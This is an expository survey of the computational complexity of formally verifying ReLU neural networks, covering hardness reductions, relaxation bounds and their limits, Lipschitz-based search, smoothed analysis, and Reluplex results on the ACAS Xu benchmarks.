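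A particular network may have far fewer regions than the bound allows, but counting them is hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove that exact counting is #P-hard for one hidden layer under any of the six definitions when the number of inputs is unrestricted. Deciding whether there is more than one region takes polynomial time with one hidden layer but is NP-hard with two. With two hidden layers, under standard assumptions, there is also no polynomial-time method that estimates the count to within an exponential factor. There is therefore no generally reliable way to predict quickly how long a verifier would take to go through all the regions.

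### Polynomial time for a fixed number of inputs

The bound on regions gives a fast algorithm only if the algorithm skips patterns that never occur. Trying all 2ⁿ patterns of a layer with n ReLUs would take 2⁵⁰ steps for fifty ReLUs, even if only 1,276 of them occur. The algorithm can instead start with the whole input region and add the ReLUs one at a time. For each ReLU, it cuts every current piece along the ReLU's hyperplane and keeps the halves that have an interior. A linear program can test each half by maximizing the margin by which a point satisfies all of the half's inequalities, and the half has an interior if this maximum is positive.

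After k ReLUs the program holds at most R(k, d) pieces, so its list never exceeds the final bound, R(n, d). For fifty ReLUs and two inputs, it cuts at most 20,875 pieces over the whole run and solves two linear programs for each, or 41,750. The network is affine on each final region, so one linear program per output inequality shows whether any input there breaks the property. For a fixed number d of inputs, R(n, d) grows like nᵈ/d!, and the total time is polynomial in n.

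In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) prove a theorem of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. Their bound on the number of linear programs grows like nᵈ⁺²/d!. Only the number of neurons varies, while the numbers of inputs and outputs, the input region and the permitted set are fixed. The region and the set must both be bounded convex polyhedra. They point out that the time is exponential in the number of inputs, so the theorem does not contradict the NP-hardness proof by Katz and colleagues, which uses one input per logical variable.

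A similar result holds for two-level lattice networks. Such a network computes N affine functions of its inputs, takes the minimum within each of M groups of them, and outputs the largest of the M minimums. The output can switch from one affine function to another only where two of them are equal. There are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so each output has at most that many hyperplanes, and the order of the N functions is fixed within each region between them. The running time grows like M·N²ᵈ⁺³, not counting the time to solve each linear program. The exponent contains 2d instead of d because the number of pairs grows like N².

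Every continuous piecewise linear function has a two-level lattice form, but Ferlez and Shoukry caution that rewriting a network in this form does not always make it easy to verify. A lattice network has to contain each of its affine functions explicitly, and some deep networks compute exponentially many, so the rewritten network would be exponentially larger than the original. Rewriting can also save space, since an affine function appears only once even if the network uses it on many separate regions.

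For an ordinary network with several hidden layers, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that repeatedly splits the input region. For each smaller region, it stores the inequalities that define the region and the affine function that the layers processed so far compute there. Within a region, the ReLUs of the next layer receive affine functions of the original inputs, so they cut the region along hyperplanes. With d inputs and n ReLUs per layer, each region splits into at most about nᵈ smaller ones. After h hidden layers there are at most about nʰᵈ regions, and the running time is nʰᵈ times a polynomial in the length of the problem's description.

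With two inputs and three hidden layers of fifty ReLUs, the bound is 1,276³, or about two billion regions, compared with about 10⁴⁵ possible activation patterns for the 150 ReLUs. Exact enumeration is barely conceivable at this size, and a fourth layer of fifty ReLUs would multiply the bound by another 1,276.

### Can the exponent be avoided?

A running time of nᵈ is polynomial for every fixed d, but the degree rises with each additional input. For n = 1,000 ReLUs and d = 10 inputs, nᵈ is 10³⁰, while 2ᵈ·n², which is also exponential in d, is only about 10⁹. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) multiplied by a polynomial whose degree does not depend on d, where f can be any function.

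Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2025), in *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, describe such an algorithm for a related problem, deciding whether a single ReLU layer always maps different inputs to different outputs. It was not known whether verification also has such an algorithm until the paper on zonotope containment showed that, under standard assumptions, it does not, even for networks with one hidden layer.

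The proof starts from a graph problem. Each node has one of k colors, and the task is to find k nodes, one of each color, that are all connected to one another. The known algorithms take roughly nᵏ time, where n is the number of nodes, and researchers doubt that the problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to k. Froese and colleagues turn the graph into a network with only k inputs, one per color. If the network had one input per node instead, the proof would not apply to networks with few inputs.

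Each node receives a whole number, and each input selects a node of its color by taking that node's number as its value. The numbers must form a Sidon set, in which different pairs always have different sums. For example, 1, 2, 4 and 8 form a Sidon set because the sums of their pairs (3, 5, 6, 9, 10 and 12) are all different, but 1, 2, 3 and 4 do not because 1 + 4 = 2 + 3. The sum of two inputs therefore identifies the pair of selected nodes, and a single hidden layer can test whether an edge joins them.

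Both tests use spikes, which are functions that rise from 0 to 1 and fall back to 0 over a short distance. Three ReLUs make one spike. For each color, the network has a spike at the number of every node of that color. For each pair of colors, it applies another set of spikes to the sum of the two inputs, one for every edge between nodes of those colors. The output adds everything up. There are k colors and k(k − 1)/2 pairs of colors, and each contributes at most 1, so the output cannot exceed

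k + k(k − 1)/2.

The output reaches this value exactly when the inputs select k nodes that are all connected to each other. If the graph contains no such group, the output stays at least 1 below this value. To see why, suppose that every color and every pair contributes something. The node spikes extend only ⅛ to either side, so each input lies within ⅛ of some node's number, and the sum of two inputs lies within ¼ of the sum of their nodes' numbers. The edge spikes extend only ¼ to either side, so only the edge joining those two nodes can contribute. All k nodes would then be connected to each other. Therefore, in a graph without such a group, some color or pair contributes 0.

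In the theorem, the inputs range over all real numbers. The same argument works on a box that contains all the node numbers, because the output can reach its maximum only at those numbers.

If verification were fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the number of inputs, the graph problem would be too. Froese and colleagues also prove a lower bound that assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, the exponent in the running time of any algorithm for one hidden layer grows at least in proportion to d. Going through the regions one by one is therefore essentially optimal in the worst case. The exponent might still be reduced by a constant factor, which could improve the running time from nᵈ to the square root of nᵈ, for example. They list this as an open question.

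The problem is hard even with small weights and sparse connections, because each hidden ReLU in the construction reads at most two inputs and the weights and biases stay polynomially small. Froese and colleagues conclude that only quite specific assumptions about a network's structure would keep the number of regions low, and that it is unclear whether trained networks satisfy any of them.

The one-layer result also has a geometric form. Suppose a network has no biases and its output is one sum of ReLUs minus another. The weight vectors of the added ReLUs define a zonotope, a polyhedron formed by adding line segments together, and those of the subtracted ReLUs define a second zonotope. For an input x, each sum measures how far its zonotope extends in the direction of x. The network therefore has a positive output for some input exactly when the first zonotope extends beyond the second in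 some direction, which means that the second does not contain the first. Deciding whether one zonotope contains another, a problem that also arises in robotics and control, is thus as hard in low dimension as the network problem is with few inputs.

More hidden layers make the problem harder still. Parameterized complexity has a sequence of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, that researchers believe are increasingly hard. Froese and colleagues show that verification with h hidden layers is at least as hard as every problem in W[h], using the layers to evaluate the alternating "and" and "or" levels of a logic formula. They also prove, again under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no algorithm can reduce the exponent in the running time from the product of layers and inputs to their sum. With ten inputs and ten hidden layers, the exponent is on the order of 100, not 20.

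### How depth undoes the benefit of few inputs

The exponent hd is small only if the number of layers is small too. A network with one input and two ReLUs per layer already shows what happens otherwise. Let

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

On the interval [0, 1], this function rises from 0 to 1 with slope 2 until x = ½, then falls back to 0 with slope −2. Its graph looks like a tent, so mathematicians call it the tent map.

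Applying T to its own output produces two tents. As x goes from 0 to ½, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) completes one tent. As x goes from ½ to 1, T(x) falls back from 1 to 0, and T(T(x)) completes another. The composed function has four linear pieces and peaks at ¼ and ¾. Each further application doubles the number of tents. Composing L copies takes L hidden layers and 2L ReLUs, and gives a function with 2ᴸ linear pieces on the interval from 0 to 1, each of width 1/2ᴸ.

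With L = 20, the network has 40 ReLUs and 1,048,576 pieces. A single hidden layer of 40 ReLUs with one input has at most 41 pieces.

This network is still easy to analyze. Each tent map sends the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, so the output region is that same interval however many copies there are. A layer-by-layer method that removes duplicates also finds this region easily, because the rising and falling halves of the tent produce the same outputs and the function's pieces therefore overlap in the output region. A large number of pieces makes plain enumeration impractical, but proving that one-input networks are hard for every method requires a reduction from a problem known to be hard.

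### Hardness with a single input

Several recent papers give such reductions, which differ in how many ReLUs each layer may have and which inputs the question covers. The table lists results from Froese and colleagues, from *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, and from Bournez and colleagues. All these results allow any number of layers.

| Inputs | ReLUs per layer | Input region | Reachability |
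|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | All real numbers | NP-hard |
| 1 | 4 | The interval [0, 1] | NP-complete |
| 1 | 3 | Only 2ⁿ points that encode truth assignments | NP-complete |
| 4 | 4 | Convex regions within [0, 1]⁴ | NP-complete |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | The interval [0, 1] | Open |
| 1 | 2 | Only the 2ⁿ encoding points | Open |
| 1 | 1 | The interval [0, 1] | Polynomial time |

Froese and colleagues encode an assignment as a single number. They start from the problem of deciding whether a logic formula has a satisfying assignment with exactly k true variables. With ten variables and k = 3, the input 472 means that variables 4, 7 and 2 are true. In general, the base is the number of variables. The first hidden layer contains a steep ramp just below each of 100, 200 and so on up to 900, and for this input the ramps add up to the leading digit, 4. The network then subtracts 400 and computes the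 next digit in the following layer. Once it has all k digits, the remaining layers evaluate the formula.

A ramp only approximates a step, so some inputs produce fractional digits. The input 399.7, for example, has a leading "digit" of 3.4. The argument still holds because the part of the network that evaluates the formula never gives a positive output when the formula has no suitable assignment, whatever real numbers it receives. The theorem covers the whole real line, but for the same reason the argument also works if the input region is an interval that contains all the encoded numbers. The result doesn't conflict with the polynomial-time algorithm for a fixed number of inputs and layers, because the number of layers here grows with k.

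The number of inputs can still affect how hard it is to answer particular questions about the output region, such as whether the network can output every real number when its input is unrestricted. With one input, we can answer this by deleting all the biases, running the network on 1 and −1, and checking whether the two outputs have opposite signs. Froese and colleagues prove that the question is NP-hard for networks with two inputs.

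The hardness of one-input networks also follows from a result on additive models, in which each input passes through its own small network and the model adds up the results. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) studies models whose small networks consist of ReLUs, and considers whether fixing some of the inputs guarantees the model's classification for all values of the others. This verification problem is coNP-hard when the inputs are real numbers, but takes polynomial time when each input has only a constant number of possible values. The lowest possible total is the sum of the small networks' minimums, so the whole problem would be easy if one could minimize a one-input network quickly. Minimizing a one-input network must therefore be hard.

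### Narrow networks

The digit-reading network of Froese and colleagues needs wide layers, with two ReLUs for almost every possible digit. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* keeps the width constant by encoding assignments in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3. In binary, the first digit jumps from 0 to 1 at ½, so no continuous function can compute it exactly. In the base-4 encoding, numbers that begin with 1 lie between ¼ and ½, and those that begin with 3 lie between ¾ and 1. A continuous function can rise in the gap between ½ and ¾, so a narrow ReLU network can read the digit exactly.

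If the input is guaranteed to be one of the 2ⁿ valid encodings, three ReLUs per layer are enough to read the digits and track the clauses. But a verifier normally has to consider every real number in an interval, and almost none of them are valid encodings. The paper's main tool is a function, computed with two ReLUs per layer, that gives zero only very close to the valid encodings when applied n times. The network carries the result in a fourth ReLU as an error value and uses it at the end, so that an invalid input cannot be mistaken for a satisfying assignment. The error has to remain detectable even though the layers that evaluate the clauses can magnify small differences exponentially.

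In Bournez and colleagues' result for width 4, the network takes four numbers as input, and the input and target regions are convex sets within the four-dimensional unit cube. The result concerns a single pass through the network and follows from their work on narrow networks that run repeatedly.

The problem is easy for networks of width 1. Each layer computes either a non-decreasing or a non-increasing function, so the whole network does too. Its output region on an interval is therefore the range between its outputs at the two endpoints, which takes two evaluations to find. Networks of width 2 can compute the iterated tent map, which has 2ᴸ pieces, but nobody has shown whether reachability is hard at that width.

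## Bounding the worst output instead of computing it

A verifier can prove that a network's output never exceeds some limit by finding any upper bound on the output that lies below the limit, without computing the exact maximum. Some upper bounds are quick to compute but can be too high to prove anything. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method always comes within a fixed factor of the maximum.

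### A network whose maximum is a graph's largest cut

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. Give each node i an input xᵢ between 0 and 1, and let the network output the sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all edges. This takes one hidden layer with two ReLUs per edge, because

|xᵢ − xⱼ| = ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ).

A cut divides the nodes into two groups, and its size is the number of edges between them. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the size of the cut that separates the 0s from the 1s. Mojtaba Soltanalian shows in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that fractional inputs cannot give a larger output. With the other inputs held fixed, the output is a convex function of xᵢ, so it is largest at one end of the interval. Each input can therefore be moved to 0 or 1 in turn without lowering the output. The network's maximum output is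 thus the size of the largest cut, and deciding whether a graph has a cut of a given size is NP-complete, like 3SAT.

The smallest interesting graph is a triangle, which has three nodes and an edge between each pair. Two of the three nodes always fall into the same group, so a cut contains at most two edges. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 1 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the true maximum is 2.

### Intervals

Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number inside the network, one layer at a time. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each entry with a positive weight and the lower limit of each entry with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the limits l and u into ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). The whole procedure takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

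For the triangle:

- each difference xᵢ − xⱼ lies between −1 and 1;
- each ReLU therefore outputs between 0 and 1;
- the six ReLUs add up to at most 6.

The bound of 6 is three times the true maximum. The output could reach 6 only if xᵢ − xⱼ and xⱼ − xᵢ were both 1, which is impossible because each is the negative of the other. Separate limits on the two numbers leave out this relation.

The error from interval propagation can grow exponentially with depth. For example, a network can chain copies of the tent map, 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½), on inputs from 0 to 1. Interval propagation bounds the two terms separately, each between 0 and 2, so it gives the first copy the range from −2 to 2. The second copy gets the range from −6 to 4, and the upper limit doubles with each further copy. After 20 copies it is 1,048,576, although the true output never exceeds 1.

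### Linear relaxation

A ReLU that receives z and outputs y satisfies y = max(0, z), and the points (z, y) form a bent line. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The smallest convex set that contains this part of the bent line is a triangle, described by

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, and y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The standard linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with these three inequalities, unless the ReLU is on or off throughout the range and therefore already affine. The rest of the network is affine, so a linear program can find the largest output that the inequalities allow. This number is an upper bound on the network's true output because every real run of the network satisfies the inequalities.

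In the graph network l = −1 and u = 1, so the third inequality becomes y ≤ (z + 1)/2. One edge has two ReLUs, which receive z and −z. Their outputs add up to at most

(z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1.

The three edges together give 3, and the linear program reaches this value. If every input is ½, every z is 0, and the inequalities allow each of the six ReLUs to output ½, although they all actually output 0.

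The relaxation gives tighter bounds than intervals because z cancels, so the bounds reflect the fact that the two ReLUs of an edge receive opposite numbers. On the tent map, the bounds are exact. The ReLU that receives x − ½ outputs between max(0, x − ½) and x/2, so the tent map's output stays between 0 and 1, and the next copy starts from the same interval.

For any graph, interval propagation gives a bound of twice the number of edges, and the relaxation gives the number of edges. The relaxed bound is therefore 3 for both the triangle and a path with three edges, although the largest cut has two edges in the triangle and three in the path. If we put each node into one of the two groups at random, each edge has an even chance of being cut, so some cut contains at least half of the edges. This means the relaxed bound is at most twice the size of the largest cut.

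The linear program needs the limits l and u for every ReLU, and finding the best ones takes two more linear programs per ReLU. Faster methods avoid linear programming. They keep one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound per ReLU and substitute them backward through the network until the output has linear bounds in terms of the inputs alone. The computation they need grows with the square of the number of layers, according to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019). For the triangle, a single substitution already gives 3.

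Intervals and linear relaxations are both incomplete verifiers that run in polynomial time. The relaxation proves that the triangle's output stays below 4, but intervals don't. Neither method proves that the output stays below 2½, although it does.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues showed that many published methods are versions of one scheme, which replaces each activation function with convex bounds over the range of its input. None of these methods can give a better bound than the linear program that uses the tightest bounds for every ReLU. Some methods work on the dual problem, in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound, but the team proved that the best dual bound equals the linear program's. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier, and it is 3 for the triangle graph.

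"A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks" tests how much the barrier matters in practice by solving the best relaxation for image classifiers, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 nodes. The table shows the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some permitted change, for networks with two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs each, trained to recognize handwritten digits. The exact method was MILP with a time limit of one hour, and when it ran out of time it gave only a range containing the true value.

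| How the network was trained | Largest change per pixel | True robust error (MILP) | Upper bound from the best relaxation | Upper bound from a fast relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.03 | 20.4% to 48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.3% to 34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| To make a relaxed bound small | 0.1 | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

For the network trained on attacked images, even the best relaxation overstated the robust error by at least 27 percentage points. Switching from a fast relaxation to the best one reduced the overstatement by only about ten points. A second experiment compared the largest change that relaxations could certify as harmless with the smallest change that a gradient-based attack needed to succeed. For digit classifiers trained normally or on attacked images, the attack's change was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified one.

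The third network, unlike the others, was trained to minimize a relaxed bound. This made the relaxation nearly exact, and MILP finished within the hour. The network misclassified 4.1% of unaltered images, compared with 2.1% for the normally trained one. Training it to withstand changes of 0.3 per pixel raised that error to 39%. The looseness of a relaxation thus depends on the network as well as the method, and training can reduce it, though the network loses some accuracy.

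### Considering several ReLUs together

The barrier applies to methods that describe each ReLU only by the single number z it receives. A method can get past it by using the separate numbers that make up z. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates this with the network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which computes the larger of two inputs between 0 and 1. The standard relaxation allows the ReLU to output up to (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which gives an upper bound of 1½ on the network's output, reached at x₁ = x₂ = 1. But both inputs are at most 1, so the ReLU outputs at most 1 − x₂. Adding this inequality lowers the bound to 1, the exact maximum.

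*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) uses tighter inequalities for individual ReLUs, and its fast version proved more properties than the strongest method subject to the barrier. But this kind of tightening doesn't help with the triangle graph, because it still allows each of the six ReLUs to output ½ when all inputs are ½.

The triangle needs the inequality that the outputs of all six ReLUs add up to at most 2. A multi-neuron relaxation can include such inequalities. The tightest one for a layer describes the convex hull of the layer's possible input-output pairs, which is the smallest convex set containing them. A linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull, so this relaxation is always exact for a network with one hidden layer. It is therefore hard to compute, because its value for the graph network is the size of the largest cut. Multi-neuron relaxations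 that can be solved in polynomial time can include only some of the inequalities.

With more than one hidden layer, even unlimited computation within each layer is not enough. Mao and colleagues give a network whose first layer has the output region already computed for another example, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a spike along each axis that reaches out to 2. The second layer then computes

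|u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|,

where u₁ and u₂ are the first layer's outputs. On the true region this is never less than 1. The convex hull of the region is the larger triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and it contains the point (1, 1), where the expression is 0. A relaxation that passes a convex set from one layer to the next therefore gives a lower bound of at most 0 instead of 1. Multiplying the output by a constant makes the error as large as one likes.

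A relaxation could also treat several consecutive layers as one block. Mao and colleagues prove that this fails too, unless the block covers the whole network. If each block covers only a fixed fraction of the layers, even 99%, one can add layers that leave their inputs unchanged until no block spans both the first and last parts of the network. They call this result a universal convex barrier and extend it to smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid.

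They also found two ways to make multi-neuron relaxations exact. The first appends a few ReLUs that clip the output to its true range. This does not change the function on the input region, but it requires knowing the true range in advance, so it is not a usable algorithm. The construction still shows that every continuous piecewise linear function has some network for which the relaxation is exact. Single-neuron relaxations lack this property. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that the standard relaxation can be exact for any convex piecewise linear function of one input. But according to Mao and colleagues, it does not give exact bounds for any network that computes the larger of two inputs.

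The second way is to split the input region into parts whose images remain convex through every layer. Complete verifiers also combine relaxation with splitting in a method called branch and bound. Under the stopping rules that Mao and colleagues analyze, multi-neuron relaxations never need more parts than single-neuron ones, and on one family of networks they need exponentially fewer. But each part takes longer to process with a multi-neuron relaxation, so using fewer parts does not always save time.

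### No constant factor

On the graph network, the standard relaxation gives a bound at most twice the true worst output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, which Froese, Grillo and Skutella presented at the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, shows that no such guarantee is possible for all networks with one hidden layer, even with a larger factor such as 10 or 1,000, unless P equals NP.

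The proof gives each edge of a graph a weight, which may be negative, and multiplies |xᵢ − xⱼ| by that weight. Negative weights allow terms to cancel. For the triangle with weights 1, −1 and −1, the network computes

|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ − x₃| − |x₂ − x₃|.

This is never positive, because the distance from x₁ to x₂ is at most the distance from x₁ to x₃ plus the distance from x₃ to x₂. The maximum is 0, reached when all inputs are equal. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2 and the standard relaxation gives 1, so neither bound is within a finite factor of the maximum.

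Deciding whether a graph with such weights has a cut of positive total weight is NP-complete. Suppose a fast algorithm returned, for every network, a number a such that

a ≤ maximum ≤ C·a

for some constant C. The maximum is at least 0, since equal inputs give 0. If it is exactly 0, then a cannot be positive. If it is positive, a must be positive too. The sign of a would therefore solve the cut problem, whatever the value of C.

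The theorem covers almost any input region. It considers a sequence of regions in growing dimension and requires only that, for every k, one of them contains a k-dimensional ball whose center and surrounding flat k-dimensional space a program can output in time polynomial in k. Boxes, balls, the whole space and polyhedra with the origin in their interior all qualify. The size of the ball doesn't matter because the weighted graph network has no biases, so halving every input halves the output. If the output is positive anywhere, it is also positive at points arbitrarily close to the origin, and shifting the network moves these points close to the center of any given ball.

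Having few inputs does not help much either. In the paper on zonotope containment, Froese and colleagues prove that approximating the maximum within any factor is W[h]-hard for networks with h hidden layers when parameterized by the number of inputs. Under standard assumptions, the degree of the polynomial running time must therefore grow with the number of inputs, as it does for exact verification.

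These proofs rely on networks whose maximum is 0 or just above it, where even a small absolute error can be a large relative error. An engineer might be satisfied with an answer that is off by at most 0.01.

### What an error tolerance buys

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, build such a tolerance ε into the problem. Their tool computes the smallest and largest values of a function of the network's outputs, each to within ε. It needs a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most K·t. It works without determining which ReLUs are on, and it can handle smooth activation functions.

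With one input, the search for the minimum works as follows.

1. Evaluate the network at a few points. Between two neighboring points, the output cannot fall faster than slope K allows, so it stays above a V-shaped lower bound. Together these bounds look like the teeth of a saw.
2. Evaluate the network at the tip of the lowest tooth, which replaces that tooth with two shallower ones.
3. Stop when the lowest tip is within ε of the lowest output found so far.

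With several inputs, the tool nests these searches, so each evaluation in the outer search runs a complete inner search over the remaining inputs.

Ruan and colleagues say that the tool's performance does not depend on the size of the network. For a fixed K, this is true of the number of evaluations, but that number depends heavily on the tolerance ε and the number of inputs d. On a unit interval, evenly spaced points achieve tolerance ε after about K/(2ε) evaluations, which is 500 for K = 10 and ε = 0.01. A grid for d inputs needs the d-th power of this, which is 250,000 for two inputs and far too many to compute for an image. The adaptive search can skip many points, but not when the output is nearly constant, because then all the teeth are about equally deep.

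K can be exponentially large. Composing twenty copies of the tent map takes only 40 ReLUs and produces slopes of about a million. Computing the smallest valid K is also NP-hard, according to Froese and colleagues. Ruan and colleagues suggest estimating K during the search by multiplying the steepest slope between neighboring points by a safety factor. They argue that the estimate becomes valid in the limit, but a real run stops after finitely many steps. If the first few points have equal outputs, the estimated slope is zero and the search ends immediately, even if the function has a spike between them.

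When ε is part of the problem's description, a small tolerance takes few digits to write down but a lot of time to achieve, because each additional binary digit in ε doubles the number of grid points per input. NP-hardness does not require a very small ε. The graph network's maximum is a whole number, so knowing it to within ¼ determines it exactly. If we divide the output by the number of edges to keep it between 0 and 1, a tolerance of ¼ divided by the number of edges still determines the maximum exactly, and the number of digits needed to write that tolerance grows only logarithmically with the number of edges.

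A tolerance does help when K, ε and the number of inputs are all fixed, because the number of evaluations is then bounded regardless of the network's size. But if the computed maximum lies within ε of the safety limit, the result doesn't establish whether the network is safe.

### Hard instances with random noise

A remaining objection is that the hard instances may depend on exact weights. The 3SAT reduction guarantees a gap of only 1 between the maximum outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. This gap doesn't grow with the formula, so small random errors in thousands of weights could add up to more than 1. Perhaps verification is easy when the weights are slightly noisy, as they are in any trained network.

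Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise. It measures an algorithm's running time, averaged over random noise, when an adversary chooses the worst possible instance and the noise then slightly changes every number in it. Spielman and Teng used it in 2004 to explain why the simplex method for linear programming is fast in practice although it takes exponential time in the worst case.

Soltanalian's technical report of July 2026 argues that no similar explanation can cover exact verification of all ReLU networks. It uses a 3SAT network with four ReLUs per clause, in which a negated variable again has the value 1 − x. Each of the three literals in a clause has a unit

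ReLU(value − ½), with output weight ⅔,

and the clause has one more unit

ReLU(average of the three values − ⅓), with output weight −1.

When all inputs are 0 or 1, the fourth unit removes the surplus from clauses with more than one true literal.

| True literals in the clause | Literal units add | Fourth unit subtracts | Clause total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
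| 3 | 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

Every satisfied clause thus contributes exactly ⅓. For a formula with m clauses, the network's maximum over the whole box is

(m − unsatisfied)/3,

where "unsatisfied" is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

Fractional inputs cannot give a higher output, by a rounding argument like the one for the earlier 3SAT network. The output can be rewritten so that each clause adds the average of its three values, capped at ⅓, and an input at distance δ from the nearer of 0 and 1 subtracts δ/3 for every literal in which it appears. A clause that is false after rounding added no more than its literals subtracted, and every other clause added at most ⅓, which is what it adds after rounding, so rounding never lowers the output.

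The reduction starts from Håstad's theorem, so a formula with m clauses is either satisfiable or has at least a tenth of its clauses false under every assignment. The network's maximum output is m/3 = 20m/60 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 18m/60 otherwise. Setting the safety limit at 19m/60 leaves the maximum at least m/60 from the limit in both cases, and this margin grows in proportion to the number of clauses.

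The noise adds an independent, normally distributed random number with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, all of which start between −1 and 1. Soltanalian bounds how much each parameter can affect the output anywhere in the box, and these influences add up to at most 23m. The disturbances average about 0.0004 in size, so their total effect averages at most about 0.009m, roughly half the margin of 0.017m. Because the disturbances are independent, they are rarely all large together, and the probability that noise changes the correct answer is at most e^(−m/8). Copying the formula ensures at least 64 clauses, which makes this probability less than 1 in 2,000.

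Suppose an exact verifier had polynomial expected running time on every network with this noise. To decide whether a formula is satisfiable, a program could build the network, add the noise, run the verifier for up to 100 times its expected running time, and answer yes if the verifier reports a violation. The program has about a 2% chance of failing, either because the noise changes the answer, the time runs out, or its approximation of normally distributed noise affects the result.

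Such a program would place an NP-complete problem, and therefore all of NP, in BPP, the class of yes/no questions that a randomized program can answer in polynomial time with at most a ⅓ chance of error on every instance. Repeating the program and taking the majority answer makes errors extremely rare, so BPP is a reasonable model of what computers can solve efficiently with random numbers. Most researchers consider it about as unlikely that BPP contains NP as that P = NP.

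Numerical tests in the report illustrate why the margin has to grow. Soltanalian joined up to 128 copies of a small unsatisfiable formula, which always leaves one clause false. As he added copies, the noise level at which his bound still guaranteed the answer half the time stayed near 0.0011. When only one of the joined formulas was unsatisfiable, that noise level fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085.

The report has a single author, who acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. Readers can check the main steps by hand, but the result is not yet as well established as the older hardness theorems. It concerns noise around base networks that an adversary chose, and does not establish how long verification takes for typical trained networks. Soltanalian notes that fast methods may exist for networks with few inputs, with few ReLUs that can switch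 between on and off, or with margins that training produced. The digit classifier that Salman and colleagues trained to have a small relaxed bound, which MILP could verify within an hour per image, belongs to this last group.

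## Complete verifiers on aircraft and competition benchmarks

Although reachability is NP-complete, complete verifiers can prove or disprove many properties of trained networks in seconds or minutes. The prototype ACAS Xu networks were an early test case, and researchers still use them to compare verifiers.

### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The prototype has 45 networks, each with five inputs, 300 ReLUs in six layers and five outputs. The inputs describe the state of the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them. Each output is a score for one possible advisory, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. In 2017 Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties that the networks should have and built a program, Reluplex, to check them. The networks were about ten times as large as those earlier programs could analyze.

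Those earlier programs translated every ReLU into an "or" between its on case and its off case. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the number of combinations to explore then quickly grows exponentially. Reluplex postpones the choice. As *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) describes, it lets the number z that a ReLU receives and the number h that it outputs disagree for a while:

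1. Ignore the condition h = max(0, z) and use the simplex method to find values that satisfy all the linear conditions, including those for the input region and the forbidden outputs. If there are none, no input violates the property.
2. Look for a ReLU whose z and h do not match. If there is none, the values contain a violating input.
3. Otherwise change z or h so that they match, and return to step 1 to restore the linear conditions.
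4. If repairs do not settle a ReLU, split the problem into its on and off cases and search each one.

The small network with outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) shows why the last step is necessary. Suppose we look for an input that makes both outputs at least 0.4. The simplex method may return x = 0 with both outputs equal to 0.4, although ReLU(0) is 0. Changing x to 0.4 repairs the output ReLU(x), but then −x is −0.4, so the other output should be 0. Changing x to −0.4 repairs that output but breaks ReLU(x) again. These repairs would alternate forever. A single split ends the search because ReLU(−x) must be 0 when x ≥ 0, and ReLU(x) must be 0 when x ≤ 0. In larger networks, many ReLUs never need a split.

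Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the original running times on ACAS Xu ranged from seconds to days, and that some runs did not finish. Their competition used the same networks, checking four properties on all 45 and the other six on one network each. Each of the resulting 186 instances had a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all 186, showing that the property holds in 139 and fails in 47, and produced a violating input for every failure.

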